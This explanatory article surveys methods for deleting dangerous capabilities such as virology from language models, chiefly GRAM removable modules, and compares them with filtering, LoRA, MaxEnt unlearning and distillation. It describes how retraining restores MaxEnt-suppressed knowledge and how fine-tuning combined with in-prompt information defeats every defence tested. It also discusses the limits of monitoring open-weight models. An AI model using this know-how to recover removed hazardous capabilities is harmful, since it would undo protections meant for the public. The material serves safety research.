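On general text, the core and all the shared weights learn as usual. In a fraction of the batches, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns, which helps the core work well with or without modules. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from this text, while the other modules are off and learn nothing.

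In the main experiments, the general weights also learned from 30% or 50% of the virology batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen on such text. Roland and colleagues treat this fraction as adjustable. Raising it improves the model with the module on, but leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the module is deleted.

### The compute ratio

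A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes far more training late in a run than early on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. Their baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data, and they fit a curve to its loss on each domain over time. The compute ratio of another model is

compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach the other model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss)

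Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 3.5 after 1,000 steps, 2.8 after 5,000 and 2.5 at the end. If a GRAM model with the virology module on also has a loss of 2.5, its compute ratio is 10,000/10,000, or 1. If deleting the module raises the loss to 2.8, the ratio falls to 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. If the loss rises to 3.5 instead, the ratio falls to 1,000/10,000, or 0.1.

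General knowledge of English and science helps a model predict a virology paper, so the target is the filtered model's ratio, not zero. For the same reason, a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that half of the model's virology knowledge remains.

### Forty-eight kinds of story

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each had a module, and the other 44 formed the core data. The models had 26 million parameters.

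Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five other methods, of which data filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt are the most relevant here. Data filtering required five separate models, one trained without any of the four topics and four trained with one topic each. The LoRA method trained a model on the core data alone, froze it, and then trained a removable low-rank update for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, fine-tuned a model trained on all the data so that, on the forbidden stories, it spread probability as evenly as possible over the possible next tokens.

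The table gives average compute ratios for GRAM and these three methods. The last column gives the ratios for the removed topics after retraining on 128 stories from each topic.

| Method | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
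| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost exactly matched filtering in every column. LoRA's lower figures for the removed topics partly reflect a weaker model, since it also did worse on the core topics. MaxEnt initially removed less, and retraining restored nearly all of what it had removed. Assuming the baseline would stay at 1 after the same retraining, the hidden share is roughly 87% for MaxEnt and about zero for GRAM. These estimates are loose because MaxEnt's results varied a lot between runs.

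One prompt began with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for aliens on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in his yard. Without the module, it wrote that Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. This version still fitted the sound but no longer attributed it to a spaceship.

Roland and colleagues also increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. The core ratio stayed at about 0.88, but the topics became slightly harder to remove, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

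### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each domain had only about 40 million tokens. The core data included general scientific papers in the same format, so that a module for virology would not simply learn what a scientific paper looks like.

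GRAM and LoRA both came close to data filtering on the core data, on the domains kept and on the domains removed, with a fifth of the training computation. The researchers then retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. Removal by filtering, GRAM and LoRA withstood this well, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

LoRA's success helps show how much GRAM adds. A low-rank update is easy to subtract, which is a weakness in unlearning but an advantage here. The original weights never learned from the sensitive text, so subtracting the update leaves a model trained only on filtered data. However, LoRA has limited capacity, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the small amount of text per domain favours it.

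GRAM did as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four together. LoRA got worse in every domain when the researchers added all four updates. A single GRAM model can therefore provide 16 combinations of domains, while filtering would require a separate training run for each combination.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

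Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data along with the model. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed domains fell. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a domain.

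Roland and colleagues point out in a companion post that larger models with a module deleted are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, even though they fall further behind an unfiltered baseline of their own size. A developer worried about weapons needs to know the model's absolute ability rather than its gap from that baseline.

Removed domains also became harder to recover as models got larger, but every model was retrained on the same half-million tokens. For the largest models, this was a much smaller share of the original training data. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

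### Training with half the labels

In a further test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept every module on and updated all the weights when training on this text. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its core ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

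Absorption would explain the advantage, though Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. The comparison also puts filtering at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a developer with labels for half the data could train a classifier on them and use it to find much of the rest. GRAM's advantage would then depend on the documents the classifier missed, which would not be a random half of the data. The companion post lists errors of this kind as an open question.

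All of GRAM's results measure next-token prediction, so they do not show whether a model could still help someone carry out a dangerous task. No one has shown how to train a GRAM model to follow users' requests (instruction tuning) without weakening the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

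Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM can't help with a model that has already finished training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee, Foote and colleagues, describes a method for such models. The developer first suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model from scratch to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. Because the new model learns from those outputs and doesn't inherit any weights, it should not acquire capabilities that remain in the old model but don't appear in its outputs.

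Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean supports this reasoning. Only the imitator with fresh weights was about as slow to learn Korean as a model that had never seen it. Distillation also gave the most lasting removal in Kodama and colleagues' small networks.

The method turns suppression into something close to removal, but it requires training another model. It also depends on how thorough the suppression was, because the new model can learn any virology that remains in the text the old model produces for it.

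### When the capability is entangled with general knowledge

To confine a capability, developers must decide what goes into the module and what stays in the core. Cloud and colleagues note that biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A model could learn enough about making them from ordinary biology texts, even if the developer removed every document about weapons. Removing the ordinary texts too would make the model useless to biologists.

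They reply that gradient routing could, in principle, isolate a narrower set of abilities than a filter can remove. However, they accept that when two capabilities depend on the same knowledge, removing one may necessarily harm the other. In their virology experiment, the deletion hurt performance on general text more than on biology, which gives little reason to think the narrower separation is easy.

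Results from filtering are somewhat more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the discarded documents with scientific ones that their classifier had approved, to keep the share of science in the data about the same, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families of viruses had little effect on the families that remained. But scientific knowledge lacks the fairly clear boundaries that separate protein families.

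With GRAM, a developer who can't remove virology without harming useful biology can leave the virology module on for vetted scientists and delete it for everyone else. The public version still gets worse at useful biology because it is entangled with virology, but the people who most need the knowledge keep it. This works only while the developer controls access. Anyone who releases a model's weights has to choose one version and delete the modules it excludes first.

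### When a model can look up or work out what it lacks

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information, such as virology, when it appeared in the prompt, even though filtering had kept it out of the weights. A search tool would put such information in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking complemented each other, but no defence the researchers tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplying the information in the prompt.

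A reader of an online post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge on their own. Someone replied that it would, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can see what the model reads and intervene before it gives dangerous instructions. Reading millions of tokens of virology also takes a lot of computation that a model already trained on the subject would not need.

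The first part of this reply relies on monitoring, and a developer with reliable enough monitoring might not need to remove anything. Removal is then mainly a backup in case the monitoring fails. Nobody monitors an open-weight model, so the protection is the time, skill and money needed to find the missing material and give it to the model.

A model might be able to work out some of what was removed from its training data by using the data that remains, and Maiwald and colleagues have some evidence on how much. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. The filtered model had made up for part of what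 it lacked without seeing any viral proteins, but the rest seemed to require viral data. These models only predict sequences, and a language model that can reason through a problem and test its ideas may be able to reconstruct more.
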